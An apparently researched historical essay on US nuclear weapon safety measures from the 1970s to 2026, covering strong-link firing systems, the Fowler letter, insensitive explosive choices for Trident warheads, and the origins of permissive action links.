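The tests ran from 1969 to 1972. The engineers first hoped to write a handbook for designers on how each material behaves under extreme conditions, an aim that Stevens later called naive. For two years they tested bare materials, such as the plastic coatings on copper wire. When heated without oxygen, plastics that insulate well at normal temperatures decomposed permanently and then conducted electricity over a range of temperatures. The engineers next tested complete circuit boards sealed in protective plastic. By early 1972 they had found that every combination of board and plastic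 they tried would short-circuit under some range of temperatures and heating times.

After a fire or crushing, a weapon's circuit diagram no longer showed which of its parts were connected. Weaver reports that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, and that an impact could force a switch closed.

One of the damaged boards came from the W72, a warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. A very high current in its ground circuit had charred the plastic and spattered metal between circuits that were supposed to be separate. Sandia had just finished developing the W72, and only a few units had reached the military, none of them yet deployed. The laboratory's managers immediately urged the government to stop production and recall those units. Engineers then added fuses to the recalled warheads and to all later ones.

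The new evidence also affected the Army's Safeguard system of missile interceptors. In May 1972 the Army's own nuclear safety committee, advised by a Sandia engineer, unanimously found that the equipment connecting the warhead to the missile would not prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident. The Army's project office appealed to Walske, who ordered a special assessment. A Sandia analyst found that a single electrical fault could defeat a safety switch in the launch circuits of one of the missiles. The Army corrected the faults it could. For the rest, it accepted a rule against connecting the warhead until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo, although this made operations harder.

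Officials responded quickly in both cases, which concerned weapons that had not yet entered service. Stopping a production line is embarrassing and can be expensive, but it does not take a weapon away from a commander who is counting on it. Walske could also delay the Safeguard system's deployment, whereas no comparable deadline applied to bombs that had been on aircraft for ten years.

### First use on the B61-5 bomb

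ENDS became the standard approach for new designs in about 1972. According to the House Armed Services Committee panel, the first bomb to carry it was the Air Force's B61-5, in 1977. Stevens also writes that the B61-5 reached production late that year, though Peurifoy later gave the date as 1976. It therefore took four or five years to go from a workable design to first use.

The new bomb did not always have its full protection. The F-4, an older fighter-bomber that carried it, lacked the equipment to send the bomb its arming signals after take-off, so the Air Force had required a switch on the outside of the bomb that could override one of its two safety components. Under the Air Force's proposed safety rules, crews would set the override when they loaded the bomb for quick reaction alert, in which armed aircraft or missiles are kept ready for use within minutes, and leave it set for the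 whole alert period.

Sandia objected in December 1977. F-4s had had at least five stray-voltage incidents in the previous four years, and one had operated a safety component in a bomb. By the House panel's figures, overriding one strong link would raise the chance of failure from one in a million to one in a thousand. A review team visited an air base in West Germany and recommended approving the rules, but Sandia's representative, Leon Smith, argued that crews could wait until just before take-off to set the override and still meet their deadline. Sandia did not take its objection further, and Stevens is certain that this was partly because the F-4 would soon be retired from this role.

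### The Fowler letter

Soon after Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, he reviewed what the new findings meant for weapons already in service. By the end of the year he had concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk. He proposed fitting ENDS to four older types of bomb (the B28, B43, B57 and an early version of the B61), and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

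Sandia's senior managers heard the proposal on February 1, 1974. Their reactions reportedly ranged from indifference to open opposition. The main opponents were two vice presidents, Tom Cook, who ran the laboratory's California branch, and Al Narath, who ran research. They raised three objections:

- Recommending a retrofit would suggest that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect.
- New weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway.
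- A retrofit would spend resources on existing weapons that could go to challenging research.

The objection about Sandia's reputation had nothing to do with the bombs' safety, and the laboratory had recently admitted a fault in the W72. The argument about replacement was better, because refitting a bomb that is about to retire achieves little, but its strength depended entirely on how soon the new weapons would arrive. The concern about research was reasonable for a laboratory that had just been through its first major layoff, in 1973, but it was about what Sandia's engineers would work on and gave no reason to think the risk was small. Cook and Narath won the argument, but they might have put their case differently from Stevens, who is the source for all three objections and sympathised with the other side.

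Fowler and Peurifoy then took their concerns outside the laboratory. In April 1974 they briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's military applications division, but got little or no response. They put their concerns on record in a letter from Fowler to Graves dated November 15, 1974, which became known as the Fowler letter. Some people in the Pentagon called it "the Halloween letter" because it supposedly shocked Don Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who was the Defense Department's senior official for atomic weapons.

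Since 1970, Sandia had been studying how stockpiled weapons would behave in accidents. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reproduces what appears to be the letter. According to that text, the review began with weapons carried by aircraft because their safety switches had been involved in frequent incidents and aircraft had a history of accidents with nuclear weapons aboard. Besides bombs, the review covered the Genie air-to-air rocket, the Hound Dog and SRAM-A missiles, and the Walleye.

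Fowler asked for a joint programme to run from 1975 to 1985. The government would either retire seven types of weapon or retrofit them with ENDS, and would replace four more types with new weapons that had it. For the meantime, Fowler recommended telling the Secretary of Defense about the risks of keeping the existing weapons on quick reaction alert, and limiting such alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

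Fowler's request was fairly moderate, since he accepted replacement for some weapons and allowed ten years for the whole programme. The proposed limit on alerts could have reduced the risk soonest, because it needed no new hardware. It would also have hurt the military most directly, by reducing readiness.

Officials could later disagree with a briefing, forget it or deny having understood it, but the letter left a dated record that the government had received a warning, signed by a vice president of the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems. Peurifoy believed this was why it caused such anger in Washington.

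### The burned-board briefings

After the letter, Cotter and Graves visited Sandia, where Spray showed them an exhibit of weapon parts that had burned or been crushed in tests and real accidents. According to Stevens, who heard about it from others, they reacted so angrily that "their comments defied reason".

The exhibit and Spray's talk became known as the burned-board briefing. Sandia gave it about 245 times between January 1975 and mid-1985. By then, about 800 people from outside the laboratory had seen it, including civilian heads of the military services, generals and admirals, and Air Force science advisers. By 1990, about 5,000 people had seen it, including Sandia's own staff.

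The briefings had a practical advantage over a probability calculation because an official with no engineering training could see that a supposedly insulating board had become a conductor. But a burned board shows only that a dangerous connection is possible, not how likely the right current is to reach the right place in a real crash. A sceptic could accept this evidence and still think the risk too small to justify retrofitting several types of bomb. Most of the people briefed also had no authority over the stockpile budget, so even a large number of briefings led to few decisions.

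### Four years from the letter to an answer

The formal response to Fowler's letter was a joint safety study of the entire stockpile, which the Defense Department approved in May 1975. Stevens describes the response to the letter as mostly delaying tactics, in which officials demanded a detailed study of each weapon system, but he also praises the quality of the work. The services and laboratories chose people for their technical ability, and Spray and a colleague gave them a common method. The working groups rated how safely each weapon's hardware would respond to an accident and ranked the accidents by severity and likelihood.

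A study of this kind was defensible because the government could not refit everything at once and needed to know which weapons to deal with first. The Defense Department also had reason to want more than one laboratory's opinion. The joint study was supposed to take a year, but getting a decision took longer, as the following dates, all from Stevens, show.

| Step | Date | Months since the Fowler letter |
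|---|---|---|
| Defense Department approves the joint study | May 1975 | 6 |
| Sandia starts turning the results into a plan | autumn 1977 | about 35 |
| Energy Department's Albuquerque office sends the plan to its headquarters | August 1978 | 45 |
| The plan goes to the Defense Department | September 1978 | 46 |
| Defense Department has given its answer | March 1979 | 52 |

The study's charter required reviews by the military services' own safety groups, which took up some of this time. A separate study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which ran from 1975 to 1977, focused on preventing unauthorised use and left accidental detonation to the joint study. Sandia never received the results of the Joint Chiefs' study. The Energy Department and its predecessors also had trouble keeping track of the issue, because the headquarters office responsible for the plan had at least three directors within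 a decade.

The 1977 plan was largely the work of Richard Brodie, a retired Air Force colonel. He had been Cotter's executive secretary before he joined Sandia as Peurifoy's assistant. Brodie scheduled weapons for retirement, retrofitting or replacement, starting with the highest risks, and kept the work within the capacity the Energy Department already planned for its laboratories and factories.

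The Defense Department endorsed the goal in principle but accepted only two of the proposed retrofit programmes, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and recommended excluding seventeen. The government eventually carried out three hardware retrofits. It met the plan's aims for six weapons by changing how it deployed them or retiring them early.

Counting only retrofits would leave out those six and understate what the plan achieved, because a weapon that leaves service or comes off an aircraft is at least as safe as one with a new switch. But agreement did not lead to quick results. The House panel cites a 1985 presidential task group, which complained that the government had identified ways to improve safety in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

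### Replacement instead of retrofit

The 1979 answer also set a general policy, which the House panel traces to a letter that year from James Wade, Cotter's successor, to the head of the Energy Department's military applications office. Under this policy, the Defense Department preferred to make the stockpile safer by replacing old weapons, and would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with producing new ones.

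There were good arguments against retrofitting old weapons with ENDS. A new weapon could have ENDS along with other improvements, while money spent on a retrofit went into a weapon that would soon be scrapped. Retrofits could also be technically difficult. Plummer and Greenwood report that the older weapons had no space for strong links in their firing systems and little space at their detonators, so engineers first had to make other parts smaller. And if a factory delayed a new bomb to refit an old one, the new bomb's ENDS would arrive later too.

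The policy's weakness was that it depended on schedules. Suppose, for illustration, that a retrofit would reach a bomb in three years and the bomb's replacement is due in six. The retrofit would then protect the bomb for only three years, which may not seem worth the money. If the replacement is late, the retrofit would protect the bomb for longer.

| What happens to the replacement | Chance | Years without ENDS if the owner waits | Years saved by a three-year retrofit |
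|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives on time | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| Arrives four years late | 30% | 10 | 7 |
| Cancelled, with a successor eight years later | 20% | 14 | 11 |

On average the retrofit saves 5.8 years:

(0.5 × 3) + (0.3 × 7) + (0.2 × 11) = 5.8

A planner who assumed the replacement would arrive on time would see only about half of the benefit. Retrofits can run late too, which would reduce the difference. But when a retrofit programme runs late, someone is at least responsible for fixing the old bomb, while a late replacement leaves the old bomb in service by default, and nobody has to decide again that its risk is acceptable.

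The stockpile's history roughly matched the third case. When the Fowler letter arrived, the only new weapon in development was the B77, a strategic bomb that would have had both ENDS and an explosive that resists fire and impact. The government cancelled it three years later. The Defense Department still made replacement its preferred policy in 1979, little more than a year after the cancellation.

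The B28 bomb was on Peurifoy's list in 1973 and in the review behind the Fowler letter. The Defense and Energy Departments judged that the B28 and B53 might behave unpredictably or undesirably in a credible accident. By 1988, fourteen years after the letter, the Air Force had finished fitting improved safety parts to the B28s and B53s that stood alert on strategic bombers, but this retrofit did not bring them up to modern safety criteria. Their replacements were due in the early 1990s, so a full retrofit in the late 1970s would have protected the older bombs for more than a decade.

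### The B77 and the price of ENDS

The main dispute about the cost of ENDS was also over the B77. When Livermore and Sandia's California branch began work on the bomb in May 1974, they had never designed a complete bomb and were new to ENDS. By mid-1977 the bomb's cost was causing alarm across the weapons laboratories and factories. Livermore blamed ENDS, complaining that Sandia's system was pricing new weapons "out of the market". The government cancelled the bomb in December 1977 because of its cost.

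Stevens calls ENDS a convenient scapegoat for the bomb's high price, which he says later reviews attributed to the many new technologies throughout the bomb. He had headed the department that produced ENDS, so he had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Livermore had an interest too, since it was developing its own detonator safety device and soon proposed replacing one of Sandia's strong links with it.

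The B61-5 is evidence for Stevens's view. It had ENDS and entered production the year the government cancelled the B77, so the safety system alone did not make a bomb unaffordable. Its parts were probably not cheap, however. Plummer and Greenwood list lower manufacturing costs among the reasons for developing the second generation of strong links, which had simpler mechanisms and fewer parts. ENDS was most likely one of many things that added noticeably to the B77's price.

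Livermore's complaint about the price of Sandia's system also helped to fix one of that system's weaknesses. Livermore's safety device began as a simple lock in the detonator, and by the late 1970s its engineers had redesigned it to work with a unique signal. Plummer and Greenwood credit Livermore with the detonator strong link that protected against damage to the cables, and two types of weapon eventually carried it.

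The House panel's 1990 description of ENDS as simple and inexpensive is compatible with Weaver's view that retrofits were drastic and expensive. In a new bomb, a strong link adds little to the total cost, and designers can leave room for it from the start. Adding one to an old weapon may require a new firing system, and technicians have to take apart and reassemble hundreds of weapons that military units want back. The panel was also assessing ENDS after engineers had spent more than a decade simplifying it.

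No figure for the cost of the three retrofits, in total or per weapon, has come to light, although budget records may contain one. The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2003) found that complete cost data did not exist even for the later warhead refurbishment programme, which began in 1996. The agency in charge requested $476 million for that programme for the 2004 budget year, but the request covered extending the lives of ageing warheads in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a safety switch.

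Without these figures, nobody outside the government can check whether the retrofits were good value. The Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy organisation, argued in 1995 that safety upgrades to nuclear weapons produced several orders of magnitude less safety per dollar than other federal safety spending. It pointed out that no one was known to have been injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident, with the possible exception of clean-up crews. But a lack of known injuries is poor evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The argument is also weaker for the 1970s, because the group was writing after bombers had come off alert, which made an accident much less likely.

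The lack of cost data also weakens the Defense Department's position. The reasons in the public record are mostly about priorities. The Pentagon said that retrofits must not interfere with new production, even though Brodie had designed his plan to fit existing production capacity. It did not say that it could not afford the retrofits, although officials may well have had estimates showing that they were too expensive.

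### Coverage in 1990

According to the House panel, 52% of the weapons in the stockpile had ENDS at the beginning of 1990, an average of four percentage points a year over the 13 years since the B61-5. At that rate, the remaining 48% would have taken until 2002. Fowler had asked for the most exposed weapons to be dealt with by 1985.

The 52% figure counts every weapon equally, although a bomb on a runway is more likely than a warhead in a silo to be in a crash or a fuel fire. If the government had started with the weapons carried by aircraft, 52% coverage could have removed much more than half of the risk. The panel's account suggests that the government did not do this consistently. Among the weapons without ENDS, the panel worried most about the SRAM-A missile on strategic bombers and various older bombs, the kinds of weapon that Fowler had put first in 1974.

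The figure also does not measure whether crews used the system as its designers intended, and the override switch on the B61-5 had shown that they might not. The work was still unfinished when the Cold War ended and the stockpile shrank. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons still in service had no strong links that used a unique signal. Full coverage therefore took more than 30 years from the 1968 safety standard and more than 20 years from the first bomb with ENDS.

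## Safer explosives and the loss of missile range

ENDS keeps stray current from firing a weapon, but it cannot stop a crash from setting off the explosive around the core and scattering plutonium, as happened at Palomares and Thule. Insensitive high explosive (IHE) greatly reduces that danger because fire and impact rarely detonate it. But it also makes a warhead heavier or less powerful, and the Navy did not want either for its long-range missiles. In 1983 officials rejected IHE for the W88, a warhead for the new Trident II submarine missile. Both types of American submarine warhead still use conventional explosive in 2026.

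### What insensitive explosive prevents

The House panel compared the two kinds of explosive on four measures. The approximate figures below come from *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a journal reprint of part of the panel's report.

| Measure | Conventional explosive | IHE |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest charge that will detonate it | 0.001 ounces | more than 4 ounces |
| Diameter below which a detonation dies out | 0.1 inches | 0.5 inches |
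| Shock pressure needed to detonate it | 20 kilobars | 90 kilobars |
| Impact speed needed to detonate it | 100 miles per hour | 1,200–1,300 miles per hour |

Impact speed matters most for weapons on aircraft. A bomber that crashes on take-off is usually moving faster than 100 miles per hour, but 1,200 miles per hour is nearly twice the top speed of a B-52.

IHE can still burn, along with the plutonium, but a fire does far less harm than an explosion. An explosion turns plutonium into particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which people can inhale and which lodge in the lungs. A fire produces mostly larger particles, which are hard to inhale and pass through the gut fairly quickly if swallowed. The House Armed Services Committee panel estimated that an explosion in one typical warhead could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres downwind, compared with about one square kilometre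 for a fire. Cost estimates for cleaning up the larger area varied widely but started at about half a billion dollars.

IHE has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive, so a designer who needs the same total energy has to use about one and a half times the weight. IHE can also affect a weapon's reliability as the explosive ages, because the insensitivity that protects the weapon in a crash can also cause a dud. The Los Alamos Study Group quotes John Immele, who ran a weapons programme at Los Alamos, telling a public hearing in 1994 that a detonation sometimes fails to cross a crack in IHE.

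IHE is also much harder than ENDS to add to an existing weapon. Changing the explosive means redesigning the nuclear part of the warhead, which in effect makes it a new weapon. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, estimated in 1991 that each type of weapon would need about six nuclear tests to prove a new design with IHE. A retrofit programme like the one Fowler proposed for ENDS was therefore not realistic, and IHE could spread only as new types of weapon replaced old ones.

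### Fire-resistant pits

A fire-resistant pit has a heat-resistant shell that keeps molten plutonium from escaping. According to the House panel, the versions available in 1990 could withstand an aircraft fuel fire of about 1,000°C for several hours. They might fail in burning missile propellant, which reaches about 2,000°C according to the Los Alamos Study Group. They would certainly fail if the explosive around them detonated, so they are of little use in a weapon that lacks IHE.

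The accident record gives a rough idea of how much each safeguard could have reduced contamination. Between 1958 and 1965, nuclear warheads burned without exploding in six accidents at Air Force bases. In the accidents at Palomares and Thule, conventional explosives in the warheads detonated. If each accident had involved one typical warhead, the panel's figures would give 6 square kilometres of contamination from the fires and 200 from the explosions. With IHE, the explosions would have been fires at worst, reducing the total from 206 square kilometres to 8, or by about 96%. Fire-resistant pits could have removed much of the remaining 8. However, the calculation ignores where the accidents happened, and a fire close to a city could harm more people than an explosion in Greenland.

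The panel wanted both features in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft, and saw no technical reason for delay. In 1991 the Air Force replied that adding fire-resistant pits to weapons that already had ENDS and IHE would create more risk than it removed. Richard Claytor, who headed the Energy Department's weapons programmes, said adding them was a very costly way to achieve a modest improvement.

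President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert that September, which removed most of the danger that the pits were meant to reduce. By 1995 only three types of weapon had these pits. The government had by then moved one of the three, the W84 cruise missile warhead, out of the active stockpile while keeping cruise missile warheads that lacked the pits. That decision looks reasonable, since a weapon in a bunker is far less likely to be in a fuel fire than one on a runway.

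### How IHE reached a quarter of the stockpile

In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee, under John Stennis, "strongly recommended" using insensitive high explosive (IHE) in all future nuclear weapons, strategic and shorter-range. The first weapon with IHE entered the stockpile in 1979. That was 21 years after Lewis Strauss warned that a crash could scatter plutonium and 13 years after the Palomares accident.

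The Defense and Energy Departments agreed on a weaker rule in 1983. New weapons would use IHE unless their design and operational requirements made the smaller, more energetic conventional explosive necessary. The exception covered many weapons, including nuclear artillery shells, which had to fit gun barrels 155 millimetres or 8 inches wide and would have performed much worse with IHE. Officials also exempted the Navy's submarine missiles.

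At the start of 1990, 25% of the stockpile had IHE, compared with 52% for ENDS. The share with IHE had grown by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year since 1979. At that rate, the whole stockpile would have had IHE in about 2023.

Restrictions on handling can partly make up for a missing safeguard. By 1990 the Energy Department flew only warheads with insensitive high explosive (IHE) and moved the rest by other means. The Defense Department had no such rule, partly because it also had to move weapons overseas. The House Armed Services Committee panel recommended a consistent policy, because the government was making more than 1,000 vehicle trips a year to move weapons, covering about a million miles.

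### The 1983 decision on the W88

The Navy's earlier missiles, Poseidon and Trident I, dated from before IHE was available. The Trident II (D5) was a much larger missile, 44 feet long and 83 inches in diameter, and according to the panel, its warhead could have used either explosive. The Navy wanted the missile to reach its maximum range with a full load of eight W88s, and with IHE it would have had to give something up. The panel listed three alternatives, and the last column of the table gives rough estimates of their effects.

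| Alternative with IHE | What the Navy would have given up | Rough effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the range and all eight warheads | A "modest" part of each warhead's yield | If the cut were 10%, about 3.5% less blast radius |
| Keep the yield and all eight warheads | Perhaps 10% of the maximum range | Up to 19% less ocean to hide in |
| Keep the range and the yield | One of the eight warheads | 12.5% fewer warheads per missile |

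Blast radius grows only with the cube root of yield, so a small cut in yield has little effect on it. A 10% loss of range has a larger effect. If a submarine has to stay within missile range of its target, the area it can use grows with the square of that range, so a 10% shorter range shrinks the area by 19%. The actual loss varies by target because of coastlines.

The Navy's concern about range was legitimate, because longer-range missiles let a submarine patrol a larger area, which makes it harder to find and destroy. But the Navy could have used IHE and kept the full range by carrying seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. The decision against IHE rested on the requirement for maximum range, full yield and eight warheads together, and on a technical judgment that IHE's safety benefit was insignificant.

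### A detonable fuel beside the warheads

Two other design choices made the type of explosive more important. Long-range American missiles used one of two classes of solid fuel. Class 1.3 fuel burns but is extremely hard to detonate, requiring a charge of more than 350 ounces (about 22 pounds). Class 1.1 fuel can be detonated by a charge of about a thousandth of an ounce, or by a shock of about 30 kilobars, which makes it almost as sensitive as the conventional explosive in a warhead.

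The Navy used class 1.1 fuel because it gives about 4% more thrust for each pound burned per second. According to the panel, switching only the third stage of the Trident II to the safer fuel would have reduced the missile's maximum range by 100 to 150 nautical miles, or less than 4%.

The missile also carried its warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor instead of on top of it, which let the Navy fit three stages inside the submarine's hull and maximise the missile's range. According to Naval Gazing (2023), a naval history blog, planners had initially favoured a layout that kept the third stage clear of the warheads and gave more room for payload.

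The panel worried about an accident while a crew was loading a missile into a submarine. If the third-stage motor detonated, its fragments would hit the sides of the warheads around it, possibly at several points at once. Their conventional explosive might then go off and scatter plutonium. One-point safety does not rule out a nuclear yield in this case, because it covers only a detonation that starts at a single point.

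Each of the three safer options would have interrupted this sequence at a different stage. Class 1.3 fuel would have made the motor very unlikely to detonate, a different layout would have put some distance between the motor and the warheads, and IHE would have made the warheads much less likely to explode when fragments hit them. The Navy rejected all three, partly because each would have reduced the missile's performance by a limited amount. Together, these choices left the missile's design with no barrier against this type of accident except the difficulty of detonating the motor.

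### The Navy's case and the panel's reply

The Navy argued mainly that its missiles were less exposed to accidents than the weapons on bombers. A bomber on alert stands fully fueled on a runway, near other aircraft taking off and landing. A submarine's missiles spend most of their time at sea, away from the public, and crews handle them under controlled conditions at a few isolated bases. Crashes and fuel fires are rare in those conditions, so an explosive that resists them is less useful on a submarine.

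The House Armed Services Committee panel argued that the government should reconsider the 1983 decision, because better computer models had revealed more uncertainty about accidents and the end of the Cold War had reduced the need for range. It did not say that the decision had been wrong. The timing was also convenient, because the Energy Department had shut down Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made the pits, so production of the W88 had stopped at an early stage. The panel pointed out that if future arms agreements reduced the number of warheads on each missile, a Trident II with IHE, safer fuel and fire-resistant pits could fly even farther than the existing version.

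The panel also noted a much cheaper remedy. The Navy normally loaded each missile into the submarine with the warheads already attached. If crews instead attached the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube, an accident while loading the missile could not involve the warheads. The Los Alamos Study Group reported in 1995 that the Navy had made this change "immediately". That may be an exaggeration, since John Deutch, a senior Defense Department official, told Congress in May 1993 that the department was still looking into such steps.

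Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety: The Case of Trident*, found that making the missile safer would have only minor effects on operations, especially if it carried fewer warheads. The change would cost several billion dollars and require a small number of nuclear tests.

Officials decided against such changes. After reviewing all ballistic missiles with nuclear warheads, the Defense Department told the Senate in March 1992 that it did not have enough evidence to justify changing either warheads or propellants. Deutch said in 1993 that putting IHE in the W88 would cost more than $3 billion and would not be worth it. Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile programme, went further and told a Senate committee that the change would bring "no gain in safety". His claim is hard to reconcile with the panel's figures for the two explosives. He could more easily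 have defended the claim that the gain was too small to justify the price.

Whether it was too small depends mainly on the chance of an accident, which nobody knew. *Notes on Trident Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a Stanford report, considered a worst case in which 10 kilograms of plutonium escaped at the Kings Bay base in Georgia with the wind blowing towards Jacksonville, 55 kilometres away. It estimated between 5 and 3,300 eventual deaths from cancer, depending on the weather and other assumptions. The physicists Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel estimated about 1,000 deaths if ten W88s exploded at the Bangor base, upwind of Seattle. For the sake of argument, they assumed a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year, which gives an average of one death a year. Over a 40-year service life, Deutch's $3 billion would then come to about $75 million for each death avoided:

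$3 billion ÷ (0.001 × 1,000 × 40) = $75 million

Fetter and von Hippel compared their similar result with cancer screening, which saved lives for $20,000 to $140,000 each. Attaching the warheads after loading the missiles would make an accident even rarer, and IHE correspondingly worse value. But the calculation counts only cancer deaths, and omits the clean-up, any nuclear yield and the political consequences, which Harvey and Michalowski considered serious. They thought the Trident programme could have survived a major accident at the height of the Cold War but very likely could not five years later, according to the Stanford University News Service. A country that depends on its submarines for deterrence therefore has a military reason to avoid such an accident.

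The $3 billion was also the cost of changing a warhead that already existed. In 1983 the W88 was still being designed, and using IHE would have meant less range, less yield or one fewer warhead per missile. Ten years later, it would have required a new design, new production and more nuclear tests, and the benefit was smaller because the Navy had a safer way to load its missiles. Even Drell and Peurifoy, who had spent years pressing for safer weapons, came to oppose redesigning the nuclear parts of warheads for safety, because they thought ending nuclear tests would do more to make the world safer. If the Trident needed further protection, they wrote, the Navy could put a blast shield around the third-stage motor, change its fuel, or remove the stage and carry four warheads instead of eight.

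### Conventional explosive in 2026

In 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group listed four types of American warhead without IHE. One of these, the W62, has since left service. The other three are still in the stockpile, according to *Weapons Activities*, the Department of Energy's budget request for 2027. The replacement dates below come from that request and, for the two submarine warheads, from a Department of Defense handbook that describes its dates as notional.

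| Warhead | Missile | In service since | Why it uses conventional explosive | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W76 | Trident II (submarine) | 1978 | Design predates the first use of IHE | about 2045–2047 |
| W78 | Minuteman III (land) | 1979 | Design predates the first use of IHE | first W87-1 in the 2033 budget year |
| W88 | Trident II (submarine) | 1989 | Officials chose it over IHE in 1983 | about 2035–2040 |

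The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds warheads for the Energy Department, reports that the W76 and W88 make up about two-thirds of deployed American warheads (NNSA 2023). Most deployed warheads therefore still contain conventional explosive. The weapons carried on aircraft, which were involved in most of the serious accidents, do have IHE, and the new W80-4 cruise missile warhead will use it too.

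The safeguard was delayed on the W76 and W78 because their designers had no IHE to use and the government has kept the warheads for decades while waiting for successors. In 1995 the W78 was expected to be retired soon, but it will now stay in service until at least the 2030s. For the W88, officials had IHE available, compared it with the alternatives and rejected it in 1983, so neither slow engineering nor an ignored warning explains the decision. Their argument about range was reasonable, but their judgment that the safety benefit was insignificant was weaker, because the panel found in 1990 that the data for a credible analysis of the missile's safety still did not exist.

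A refusal can also outlast its original reasons. The government could have reconsidered when it refurbished the W88. The programme began in 2012 with a new arming, fuzing and firing assembly and a lightning-protection connector. In 2014 or 2015 (official accounts differ), the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the two departments' weapons work, added the replacement of the explosive. The Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, calls this a "refresh" of the conventional explosive, so the replacement was also conventional. NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in July 2021 and the last one four years later, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

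By then, range was probably no longer the main obstacle. An alteration is not supposed to change what a weapon can do, and a switch to IHE would have required a different nuclear design. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so it could not have given that design the testing Kidder had recommended. Replacing the explosive with the same kind was the cautious way to keep the weapon reliable, but it committed the Navy to conventional explosive for many more years.

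New warheads have been slow to arrive. In the 2000s NNSA planned a Reliable Replacement Warhead, and its graphic *Improved Security, Safety & Manufacturability of the Reliable Replacement Warhead* lists IHE and a fire-resistant pit among the improvements. It never entered production. A later plan for warheads that could fit both land and submarine missiles also fell through, as the Heritage Foundation's *The W93/Mk7 Program* describes, and the Navy turned to its own new warhead, the W93.

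The Energy Department scheduled full engineering development of the W93 to begin in October 2026 and plans to complete the first warhead in the 2035 budget year. NNSA says the warhead will draw on designs already deployed or tested and will need no new nuclear tests. Its 2023 fact sheet says the W93 will improve safety but does not mention IHE, and neither does the programme summary in the 2027 budget request. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the W93 would use IHE, and experts quoted by Physics Today considered this likely.

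If they are right, the first Trident warhead with IHE will appear about 52 years after the Navy left it out of its missile. Even then, the older warheads will remain in service, because the W93 is meant to add to the Navy's options and reduce its reliance on the W76, which NNSA is still fitting into new re-entry bodies. The Navy has also been content with its choice of fuel. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who ran its missile programme, acknowledged in 2019 that nobody else used the detonable class 1.1 propellant, and said there was "no need to change that" (Seapower, 2019).

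## Coded locks and military resistance to them

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon, including the soldiers who guard it and the pilot who is supposed to drop it. Strong links and insensitive explosive, by contrast, protect the weapon against fires, crashes and stray electricity. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962, less than four years after Iklé's RAND study proposed locks. But crews of Minuteman missiles in the United States needed no code from outside their launch centre until 1977, and missile submarines went without one until the 1990s. The armed services accepted locks soonest where politicians insisted on them and where the services got something in return, and engineering explains little of the difference in timing.

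### How a PAL differs from a safety switch

The House Armed Services Committee panel distinguished between safety, which prevents accidents; security, which keeps unauthorised people away from a weapon; and control, which prevents unauthorised use. PALs are a form of control, and they matter most when security has failed or when one of the weapon's own custodians tries to misuse it.

A strong link is easy to confuse with a PAL because it also needs a coded signal before it will close. A PAL's code has to be secret, and a higher headquarters can withhold it from the crew until someone with authority decides to use the weapon. The crew has the equipment to send a strong link's signal, which does not need to be secret.

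The two devices should also operate at different times. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. A PAL should unlock soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew can get ready. If one switch did both jobs, entering the code on the ground would remove the protection against accidents just before take-off. Sandia therefore kept the two functions in separate hardware and gave them to separate groups of engineers.

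The earliest locks were mechanical combination locks, some of which covered a socket where the crew had to insert an arming plug. The next locks were electromechanical switches inside the weapon, which closed when the crew sent a preset number from a portable controller. Later electronic versions sit deeper in the weapon and accept several codes, so one message can release some weapons and leave others locked. They also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

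### American bombs on allied aircraft

Iklé's October 1958 study addressed deliberate misuse as well as accidents. In a later recollection reprinted in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, he wrote that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman sometimes had access to a weapon. One person could then have caused a nuclear explosion. It is unclear who first thought of a coded lock. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* notes that a congressional committee also claimed the idea and that Iklé did not push it further.

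Donald Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, invented the first suitable switch while working on a different problem. Motion sensors could not protect a demolition charge that soldiers place by hand, because it never flies. Wilkes's switch closed when it received a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon's case. In 1960 two of his colleagues described it at a routine briefing for Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos.

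That December, Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress. Earlier that year, the United States had begun placing more nuclear weapons with its allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). The law required the weapons to stay in American custody, but the visitors saw allied aircraft ready to take off with usable American bombs aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. When Agnew returned, he realized that Sandia's switch could address the committee's worry.

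A workable device existed about two years after Iklé's study, before any military service had asked for one. Stevens credits Sandia's habit of building hardware to show that an idea was feasible, well before anyone had stated a requirement for it.

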